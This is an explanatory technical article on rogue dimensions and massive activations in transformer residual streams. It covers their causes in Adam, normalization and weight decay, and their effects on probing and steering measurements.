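# Rogue dimensions in transformer residual streams: finding them and controlling for them in probing and steering

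## Background: the residual stream, probes, steering and three kinds of extreme value

Rogue dimensions are the few coordinates, sometimes only one, whose values are far larger than the rest in a transformer's internal vectors. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, most of them small and similar in size. Researchers who study what a model represents usually measure the angle between two whole vectors, average thousands of them, or fit a classifier to them. Each of these calculations adds up contributions from every coordinate, so one coordinate hundreds of times larger than the others can make up nearly the whole sum.

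### The residual stream

The vector that a token carries through the network is its residual stream. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches a course on the internals of neural networks, credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and each block of the network then adds something to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens; feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for models of the Llama type as

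$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is whatever that block computes. Applying the rule again and again gives a running sum:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j))$$

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so if an early block adds 1,000 to a coordinate, the 1,000 stays there until a later block adds something close to −1,000.

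The normalization step keeps the inputs of each block at a steady size. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \lambda_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

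with one learned weight $\lambda_j$ per coordinate. (LayerNorm, which BERT and GPT-2 use, also subtracts the average over the coordinates and adds a learned bias.) The divisor pools all the coordinates, so a single very large one shrinks every other number in the normalized vector.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that estimates some property of the text from the stream, for example whether a statement is true. In its usual form it computes

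$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labeled examples. Often they then treat $w$ as a direction with a meaning of its own. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scales such a direction to length 1, subtracts the training mean from each activation, and plots how far the activation extends along it.

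Where a probe only measures, a steering vector intervenes. The commonest recipe is the difference in means,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

the average activation on examples that have a property minus the average on examples that lack it. During a forward pass the experimenter adds a multiple of $v$ to the stream and watches whether the model's behavior shifts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that the stream varies more along concept vectors of this kind than along random directions. That is what one would expect if the vectors capture real concepts. One would also expect it if a few high-variance coordinates had leaked into them, so the observation alone cannot settle which is the case.

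### Why no coordinate should be special

In theory there should be no rogue dimensions at all. The argument rests on the fact that every block takes its input from the stream through a matrix and returns its output through another matrix. Pick any rotation $R$ of the $d$-dimensional space and replace every $h$ by $Rh$. Then change each input matrix from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and each output matrix from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $RW_{\text{out}}$. The block now receives

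$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

which is exactly what it received before, and its output arrives in the stream rotated like everything else. Rotation preserves length, so the divisor in RMSNorm does not change either. The learned weights $\lambda_j$ do act on single coordinates, but a matrix follows directly after them, and as Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out, one can absorb them into that matrix. The rotated model gives the same predictions from completely different coordinates.

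In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model whose RMSNorm had a single shared weight instead of one per coordinate, then multiplied a random rotation into all of its matrices. The loss rose slightly, by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

If the function does not depend on the choice of coordinates, a feature stored in the stream should point in an arbitrary direction. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each squared coordinate is about $1/d$, and each coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a feature of length 1,000 should therefore appear as a value of roughly 16 in every coordinate, rather than as 1,000 in one and almost nothing in the rest.

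Real models violate this prediction badly. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found values above 6 in about 20 to 60 coordinates of a typical layer. The values within one token's vector had far heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. Randomly rotating the same vectors removed the heavy tails, so they depended on the model's own coordinates. Researchers say a model has a privileged basis when its individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. This is consistent with the rotation argument, which concerns what a network can compute, not what training will find. The main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's updates separately.

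### A large mean and a large variance

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) introduced the term "rogue dimension" in *All Bark and No Bite* for coordinates with a mean far from zero and a high variance. Either property is enough to make a coordinate rogue if the coordinate dominates measures computed over all coordinates. The two properties cause different problems, and correcting for one may not correct for the other.

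In a hypothetical residual stream with 1,000 coordinates, 999 vary independently from token to token with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last equals 100 at every token. The cosine similarity of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, for every pair, so all the vectors seem to point the same way. The small differences in similarity between pairs still come from the 999 ordinary coordinates, and subtracting the average vector removes the constant coordinate's effect entirely.

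If the last coordinate is instead +100 at half of the tokens and −100 at the other half, the average cosine over random pairs is close to zero, even though each pair has a cosine of about 0.91 or −0.91, depending only on whether the two signs agree. Subtracting the average vector does not help, because this coordinate already averages zero.

The same contrast appears in a difference in means, where a constant coordinate cancels but the coordinate that jumps between +100 and −100 does not. With 50 random examples on each side, chance alone typically leaves a gap of $100\sqrt{2/50} = 20$ in that coordinate, compared with 0.2 in each ordinary coordinate. That one coordinate then accounts for about 91% of the squared length that chance contributes to the steering vector, even if it is unrelated to the property in question.

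Real coordinates can have both faults. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with a mean of 180 and an exceptionally high variance, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084.

### Massive activations, residual sinks and high-variance directions

Papers often group three different phenomena together as "outliers". The three differ in how many tokens they affect and in whether they are confined to single coordinates.

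Massive activations are extreme values at very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four such values among about 40,000 in the stream at one layer. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. All of them were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Gemma-3, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), massive activations exceed the maximum of the float16 number format, which is about 65,500. Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define as tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little meaning.

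A residual sink is a fixed coordinate that stays large at most tokens, whatever the input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term. The paper's clearest case is Qwen3-Next, which has no massive activations, since no value in the stream exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others across tokens. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also has residual sinks without massive activations. A residual sink and a massive activation can also share a coordinate. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 remains large at most of the others.

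Residual sinks will often have large means, but they need not. Qiu and colleagues rank coordinates by their average absolute value, which can be the same for a coordinate that is always near +30 and one that swings between +30 and −30. Telling the two apart requires the signed mean and the variance.

High-variance directions need not align with any coordinate. The standard way to find them is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two such directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, whose stream has 768 coordinates. The participation ratio, $(\sum_k s_k)^2 / \sum_k s_k^2$, summarizes this concentration, where $s_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal direction.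 It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $d$ if the variance is spread equally across all directions. Quemy measured 1.4 for GPT-2 and, for the final layer of the small model Pythia-70m, 113 out of a possible 512. The variance stays concentrated even when every vector is scaled to length 1. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) did this for six models and found 40–90% of the variability in 30 components.

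Many of these directions have high variance largely because of massive activations. Suppose that the first token of each passage has a value of 2,560 in one coordinate, about what is seen in LLaMA2-7B, and that every other token has a value near zero there. Over passages of 4,096 tokens, the variance of that coordinate is roughly $2560^2/4096 = 1600$. If the other 4,095 coordinates have standard deviations of about 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,000. One token in 4,096 then accounts for about 60% of the total variance. With the same model and passages of 128 tokens, the first token's share rises to 98%.

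*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) partly supports this picture. In the middle layers of ten models, the top principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Excluding the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so discarding the first token does not solve the problem in every model. Delisle and Tan's ten models included a version of the smallest Pythia model, whereas Quemy found no dominant direction in that model at any depth. The two used different samples of tokens, which could well explain this apparent conflict because the share depends so heavily on a few tokens.

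A residual stream can have extreme values along some direction even when no single coordinate looks unusual. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. Each coordinate of its stream looked Gaussian, but when they rotated the same vectors into the basis in which the blocks compute, the tails were about as heavy as in an ordinary model.

### Names and history

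The three most common names are based on different tests. "Outlier dimension" is the most widely used and the most loosely defined. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) used it for coordinates whose LayerNorm weight and bias are both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, these are coordinates 308 and 381. "Outlier feature" comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which required a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. A "rogue dimension" is defined by its effect on a measurement, with no threshold for weights or magnitudes.

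These labels are not interchangeable. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a version of the outlier-feature test to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 such coordinates, none of which had a massive activation. Qiu and colleagues say that the outliers in BERT largely correspond to massive activations. That is hard to reconcile with a brief experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues, in which up to 95% of the tokens had abnormally high values at the outlier coordinates. Coordinates with high values on so many tokens look more like residual sinks.

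In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues showed that zeroing a few dozen normalization parameters could severely degrade models of the BERT family, with a similar effect in GPT-2, and Timkey and van Schijndel found the same sort of coordinate while studying word similarity. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues ran into outliers when trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers, because a single huge value stretches the range that the 8 bits have to cover. At 6.7 billion parameters, they counted 150,000 outliers per sequence, all in six coordinates. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues studied massive activations and linked them to attention sinks. Work in 2026 has focused on the mechanism. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks that amplify a particular input direction, and found late blocks that cancel the values again. Qiu and colleagues argued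 that residual sinks work together with normalization to rescale the rest of the vector. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger for massive activations down to a single coordinate in the input of the responsible feed-forward block, at a position that is fixed for each model.

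## How training produces rogue dimensions

Rogue dimensions have very large values, and these values fall on single coordinates. The two facts need separate explanations, because a large value can be spread over many coordinates, and a feature that lines up with one coordinate can stay small. The optimizer accounts for much of the alignment with single coordinates. The size depends more on how the blocks work, where the model normalizes, and how strong the weight decay is (the routine shrinking of all weights during training).

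### Extreme values follow the coordinates of the weights

Elhage and colleagues investigated the alignment by ruling out possible causes. Their count of 20 to 60 outlier coordinates per layer includes any coordinate that exceeds 6 even once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens, so it combines coordinates that are large everywhere with coordinates that spike at a few tokens. For the experiments they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They computed it across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged the results over tokens. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. Later studies report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

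LayerNorm does not seem to be what causes rogue dimensions, even though its mean subtraction and per-dimension weights both depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single shared weight and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, heavier-tailed.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store the stream in 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lose precision when a large and a small number are added. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1,000 + 1 is still 1,000. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore keep its large features in separate coordinates from its small ones. Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished model and it barely changed, which rules out this explanation for the forward pass. Rounding could still have affected the gradients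 during training, so they also trained two models with rotations built in.

In the first of these, the shared-rotation model, the stored stream looked Gaussian, but the rotated vectors that the blocks receive had the usual heavy tails. As long as normalization treats all coordinates alike, this model would be equivalent in exact arithmetic to an ordinary model that runs on the rotated vectors. The two can differ only through rounding, because the computer stores the unrotated vectors. The heavy tails appeared in the coordinates of the weight matrices. If rounding in the stream had caused them, they should have appeared in the stored stream or disappeared.

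In the second, the independent-rotations model, every connection between the stream and a block has its own random rotation. The heavy tails almost vanished from the block inputs too, though small ones remained and were most visible in the early layers. So a single block produces only a slight preference for its own coordinates. The preference becomes strong when all the blocks share the same coordinates, because whatever one block adds to coordinate 7 also reaches the next block in coordinate 7.

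Both models trained as well as the baseline, so a 200-million-parameter transformer evidently doesn't need aligned outliers to reach the same loss. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but Elhage and colleagues had reached that conclusion by elimination and called it provisional.

### How Adam singles out coordinates

In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus compared optimizers directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a synthetic dataset of simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD. They trained the SGD model until it reached the same loss as the Adam model, which took about 16 times as many steps, so a difference in loss doesn't explain the difference in kurtosis.

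This intervention is the clearest evidence that Adam causes the alignment, but it covers only one very small model and one measure. An excess kurtosis of 0 means that no coordinate stands out, but a direction not aligned with any one coordinate still could, as in the stored stream of the shared-rotation model. A single dominant direction would distort cosine similarities in an SGD model as badly as a rogue dimension does in an ordinary model, and inspecting individual coordinates would not reveal it.

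Adam's update rule shows where the preference comes from. For a gradient $g_t$, Adam keeps two running averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t \odot g_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each parameter's step depends on the size of that parameter's own past gradients.

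If two parameters have gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step is $-\eta(1, 1)$, because $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g \odot g$ on that step. In rotated coordinates whose first axis points along the gradient, the gradient is (5, 0) and Adam's step is $-\eta(1, 0)$. In the original coordinates, that step is $-\eta(0.6, 0.8)$, which is shorter than $-\eta(1, 1)$ and points in a different direction. Plain gradient descent would move by $-\eta(3, 4)$ in either case.

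Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives the general version. Squaring entry by entry does not commute with a rotation $Q$:

$$Q(g \odot g) \neq (Qg) \odot (Qg)$$

The same holds for any fixed nonlinear function that an optimizer applies to each gradient entry separately. If an optimizer uses only the current gradient matrix $G$, rotating $G$ from the right rotates the update in the same way exactly when the update has the form $H(GG^\top)G$ for some matrix function $H$, since $GG^\top$ does not change when a rotation $Q$ turns $G$ into $GQ$.

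Singh demonstrated the broken symmetry in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. An attention head depends on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so applying the same rotation to both matrices doesn't change what the head computes. Singh trained two copies that differed only by such rotations, using the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs diverged on the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than a tiny random perturbation of the weights could explain. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. The copies did not diverge with SGD or with a variant of Adam that divides every parameter's step by the same number.

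These rotations act inside an attention head, and Singh measured weights, not outliers in the residual stream. The experiment shows that Adam is sensitive to coordinates, but not how that sensitivity produces a coordinate with a value of 1,000. Caples and Neuhaus also list this as an open question.

However, Adam's update rule stays the same if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. It favors the coordinate axes over other directions, but no single axis over the others. Because the initial weights are random, chance should decide which coordinates become rogue. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found this in three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424,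 584 and 216 in the third. A list of rogue dimensions from one training run therefore can't be reused for another, even if the architecture and data are identical.

Adam seems to be fast partly because it is sensitive to coordinates. On a task of recovering a matrix from too few measurements, Singh's variant with a single shared divisor took about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, though some structured rotations do no harm. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models lost nothing, but their rotations mixed only the side of each weight matrix that faces the stream. The independent-rotations model used per-parameter steps and reached the normal loss with almost no outliers, so Adam's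 speed does not seem to depend on the outliers.

### A changed optimizer at larger scale

If Adam causes these outliers, changing the optimizer should prevent them in a model of useful size. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, aiming for it to tolerate 4-bit quantization. The model developed no such outliers, but they had changed two other things besides the optimizer.

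In place of Adam they used Muon, which treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the gradient into $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to 1:

$$U\Sigma V^\top \mapsto UV^\top$$

Rotating $G$ rotates the result in the same way, and Muon satisfies Singh's criterion. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's training speed, compared with 75.5% for Shampoo, an older optimizer that also works on whole matrices.

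Park and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm with a version that has a single learned weight $\gamma$ for all coordinates,

$$\mathrm{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

which resembles the normalization in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. The other change concerns the embeddings. Applying Muon to the embedding matrix would have cost another 6% of training speed, so Adam stayed in charge there. To stop Adam's outliers from entering the stream with the embeddings, they inserted a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output layer. These matrices can spread a large value over many coordinates, and one can merge them into their neighbors once training is over.

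Shorter runs on 100 billion tokens tested different parts of the recipe. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam, 1,575.12 with Muon for everything except the embeddings, and 361.35 with Muon for the embeddings as well. It was 66.69 and 703.23 in two versions with only part of the architectural changes, and 0.04 with the full recipe.

Changing the optimizer for most of the weights therefore did little here, though it was enough for Caples and Neuhaus. The embeddings explain part of the gap. The stream starts as an embedding, so any coordinate where Adam has produced large values carries them into every later layer. The separate normalization weights probably explain much of the rest. Heavy tails remained when Elhage and colleagues removed those weights but kept Adam, and lighter ones remained when Park and colleagues removed Adam but kept the weights. Either alone seems able to align large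 values with coordinates at this scale, in which case removing just one would fail. The 12-million-parameter model may have been too small, or its training too short, for the weaker cause to have a visible effect.

Massive activations and residual sinks both produce heavy tails, so the kurtosis figures do not distinguish between them. Because these runs made several changes together, they are strong evidence that the combination affects alignment but weaker evidence about the effect of any one change.

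### How a feed-forward block produces a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how massive activations arise in trained Llama and Qwen models. A preference for coordinates does not by itself produce these values, which can be in the thousands.

Massive activations appear abruptly. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, and the affected tokens have ordinary values until block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the jump happens at block 14. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these step-up blocks. The blocks that follow add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the running sum hardly changes for most of the network's depth. Near the end, a few step-down blocks add values about as large as the massive activations but with the opposite sign. These are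 block 62 in Llama 2 7B and blocks 70 and 72 in Qwen3 8B.

The feed-forward blocks in these models have the form

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

where $x$ is the normalized vector of one token. The function SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so it returns large positive numbers almost unchanged. At tokens with massive activations, the step-up block operates in this range. SiLU then drops out of the formula, and each output coordinate becomes a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which is a quadratic form:

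$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x$$

The matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others. Call it $a_k$, and let $s$ be the corresponding direction, scaled to length 1. Then

$$F(x)_k \approx a_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = a_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$. The last step uses the fact that a vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ after RMSNorm, leaving the learned weights aside.

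With $d = 4096$, a vector in a random direction has $\cos^2\theta \approx 1/4096$, and the formula gives about $a_k$. A vector at 60 degrees to $s$ gives $1024\,a_k$, and one exactly along $s$ gives $4096\,a_k$. The block can therefore have little effect on nearly every token and still produce enormous values at a few. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the block a directional quadratic amplifier. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates in a model, so they become extreme at the same tokens and in almost fixed proportions.

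The first token triggers the amplifier because it can attend only to itself. With no other tokens to mix in, the attention block multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix, which turns it toward $s$. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. Periods and line breaks are in nearly the same situation as the first token because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

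None of this explains residual sinks, since the amplifier works precisely by ignoring most tokens.

### Which design choices make the values large

Studying finished models cannot show which of their parts are necessary for rogue dimensions, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens unless noted. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

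| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Older feed-forward block (GeLU) | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 637 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output; input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Element-wise squashing function in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |
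| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |

The quadratic amplifier makes massive activations easier to produce, but models without it still reached values above 600 by adding smaller amounts over several layers. Normalization matters more, because in the usual design a block normalizes its input but can add an output of any size to the stream. An extra RMSNorm on the output limits how much a block can add, and it reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without worsening perplexity.

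The smallest value in the table, 92, is about one-fortieth of the baseline and was reached without changing the optimizer. Size and alignment therefore respond to different interventions, at least for massive activations. Someone who wants a model without extreme values could keep Adam and change the normalization. That would not guarantee Gaussian coordinates. These runs tracked only the largest value, so a moderate residual sink could remain in any of them.

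### Growth and weight decay

The rows on weight decay and training length suggest that the size of a massive activation changes during training. McClendon and colleagues studied this change by training a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps and analyzing public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Small models rarely reach the usual thresholds for massive activations, so they measured the largest coordinate at the sink token, in the layer where it stands out most from the median coordinate.

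AdamW, the usual form of Adam for language models, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Let $w$ be the weights through which the blocks add to one coordinate of the stream, $u$ the gradient after Adam's division, and $\delta$ the strength of the decay. Each step replaces $w$ by $w - \eta(u + \delta w)$, and the squared length of $w$ changes by approximately

$$2\eta\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,(G - \delta), \qquad G = -\frac{w \cdot u}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

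The weights grow as long as $G$, the fractional growth that the updates contribute, exceeds $\delta$. They stop when the two are equal.

In Pythia, $\delta$ is 0.01. After Adam divides the gradients by the typical size of past gradients, $G$ is above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for random ones. Computed from the raw gradients, $G$ is only about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, which should be far too small to overcome decay. Adam makes this difference because the ratio of a steady gradient to its typical past size stays near 1 however small the gradient is, so a steady gradient of one millionth produces about the same step as a steady gradient of one hundredth. Adam therefore seems to contribute to the size of the large coordinates as well as to their alignment. The evidence on size is observational, because McClendon and colleagues measured the growth at three checkpoints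 and did not retrain the models with another optimizer.

They did test weight decay directly, by continuing training with and without it from a checkpoint near the peak. The median size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal, declining schedule. The largest coordinate was noisier and only leveled off at a constant learning rate, so the evidence that weight decay causes the decline is stronger for the vector's overall scale than for the massive activation itself.

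The massive activation's peak height was roughly proportional to $\delta^{-1/2}$, where $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. Stronger decay also made the peak occur earlier, and without decay the activation did not peak during the run. Results from the 7-billion-parameter models are consistent with this (12,275 against 3,818), so weight decay is the best-supported cause of the size of massive activations.

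Weight decay does not fully explain why the massive activation declines after its peak. At the normal decay setting, the activation declined even though the weights that produce it kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5. Each unit of weight produced less activation, and McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

The number of large coordinates also falls during training. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that end up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%, mostly because other large coordinates shrank. Those coordinates had about the same values of $G$ as the ones that stayed large, so the growth condition cannot predict which will stay large. An early checkpoint may therefore have many large coordinates where the finished model has two or three isolated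 ones.

### A second stream does not remove the outliers

Some researchers see outliers as a side effect of how the residual stream works. Blocks use the stream as scratch space, but the final prediction comes from it too, so a model may need a stable coordinate to preserve information that later blocks would otherwise overwrite. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this idea with an architecture called Ledger Residuals, which gives each token two streams. Blocks can add to the scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. They can only append to the protected stream $C$, through the rule

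$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the prediction depends on $C$ alone.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, one run per configuration, and compared them at nearly equal loss. In the larger models, the ratio of the largest coordinate's average size to the median coordinate's was 28.3 in the ordinary stream and 7.0 in the protected one. The ratio of the leading coordinate's size at the first token to its size over all tokens was 1.01 in the ordinary stream and 3.36 in the protected one. A sixfold stronger penalty on appending to $C$ lowered the first ratio to 6.3 and raised the second to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the model relies on such a feature and rebuilds it in whichever stream the prediction comes from.

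The runs show that a protected stream does not remove outlier coordinates. The claim about rebuilding is less secure, because plain copying could also explain the result. Everything in $C$ comes from $D$ through a map that starts out as the identity, and the outlier has the same index, 22, in both streams. The outliers may also be of different kinds. The ordinary model's value of 1.01 means that its outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, as expected of a residual sink, whereas the protected stream's outlier is closer to a massive activation. A much simpler change, normalizing the queries and keys, lowered the ratio to 6.8 and the first-token value to 0.13.

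### Token position and token frequency

Early researchers studying BERT-type models looked for the cause of rogue dimensions in the input. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, studied coordinates that are extreme at nearly every token, now called residual sinks. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the largest value in every vector they sampled, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 88% of them.

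They traced these coordinates to the positional embeddings, the learned vectors that such models add at the input to mark each token's position. Coordinate 588 is the largest in 99.8% of RoBERTa's positional embeddings from the fourth position onward. In BERT-base, only the first position's embedding has an extreme value at the outlier coordinate, but after the first LayerNorm the coordinate is extreme at every token. Its LayerNorm weight is the largest in the first three layers.

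Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a token's position and measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its activation. The outliers contributed the most. This is weak evidence that they encode position, because the product is large whenever the activation is large. The probe also had no offset term, and a nearly constant coordinate can act as an offset without containing any information about position.

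Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without positional embeddings, and only the model with them developed outliers. But the model without them had no access to word order, and its perplexity was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model, so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. Llama models are also evidence against position vectors as a general cause. They have massive activations even though they encode position by rotating queries and keys and add no position vector to the stream.

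Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, examined how outlier coordinates relate to token frequency. To Kovaleva and colleagues' definition of an outlier, they added the requirement that disabling the coordinate reduce accuracy on a language-understanding test by at least five times the usual amount. In BERT-base, the values of coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with the token's frequency in the training text much more strongly than those of random coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381.

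To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence, and disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had about a tenth as many separators, and accuracy fell further, from 79.2% to 47.4%. In the third model's text, rare tokens replaced half the occurrences of frequent ones, and accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

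The third result fits the frequency hypothesis, but that model was worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference. The second fits less well, because the outlier became more important when there were fewer copies of a very frequent token. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. In all three cases, the experiment measured how much removing outliers harmed the model, which need not correspond to the size of their activations.

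Outside text, Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in an image model but not in a protein model or an audio model, and they point out that the latter two have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. Vocabulary size cannot fully explain the outliers, though, because image patches do not come from a vocabulary. Skewed frequencies alone cannot explain the alignment with coordinates either. Children's stories contain common and rare words like any other English text, but the SGD model that Caples and Neuhaus trained on them had no outlier coordinates. Frequency and position may still influence which features grow large, but neither of the BERT-era studies separates that effect from the optimizer's.

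## What rogue dimensions do for the model

Anyone who wants to remove rogue dimensions first has to know whether they are noise. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that extreme activations are functional parts of a model and not merely noise. This is true of many of them, but their function depends on the kind of outlier. In some experiments, zeroing two coordinates out of 768 ruins a language model, while in others zeroing the most extreme coordinate barely changes the predictions. Much of this difference comes from how many coordinates the experimenters removed, and in which layers.

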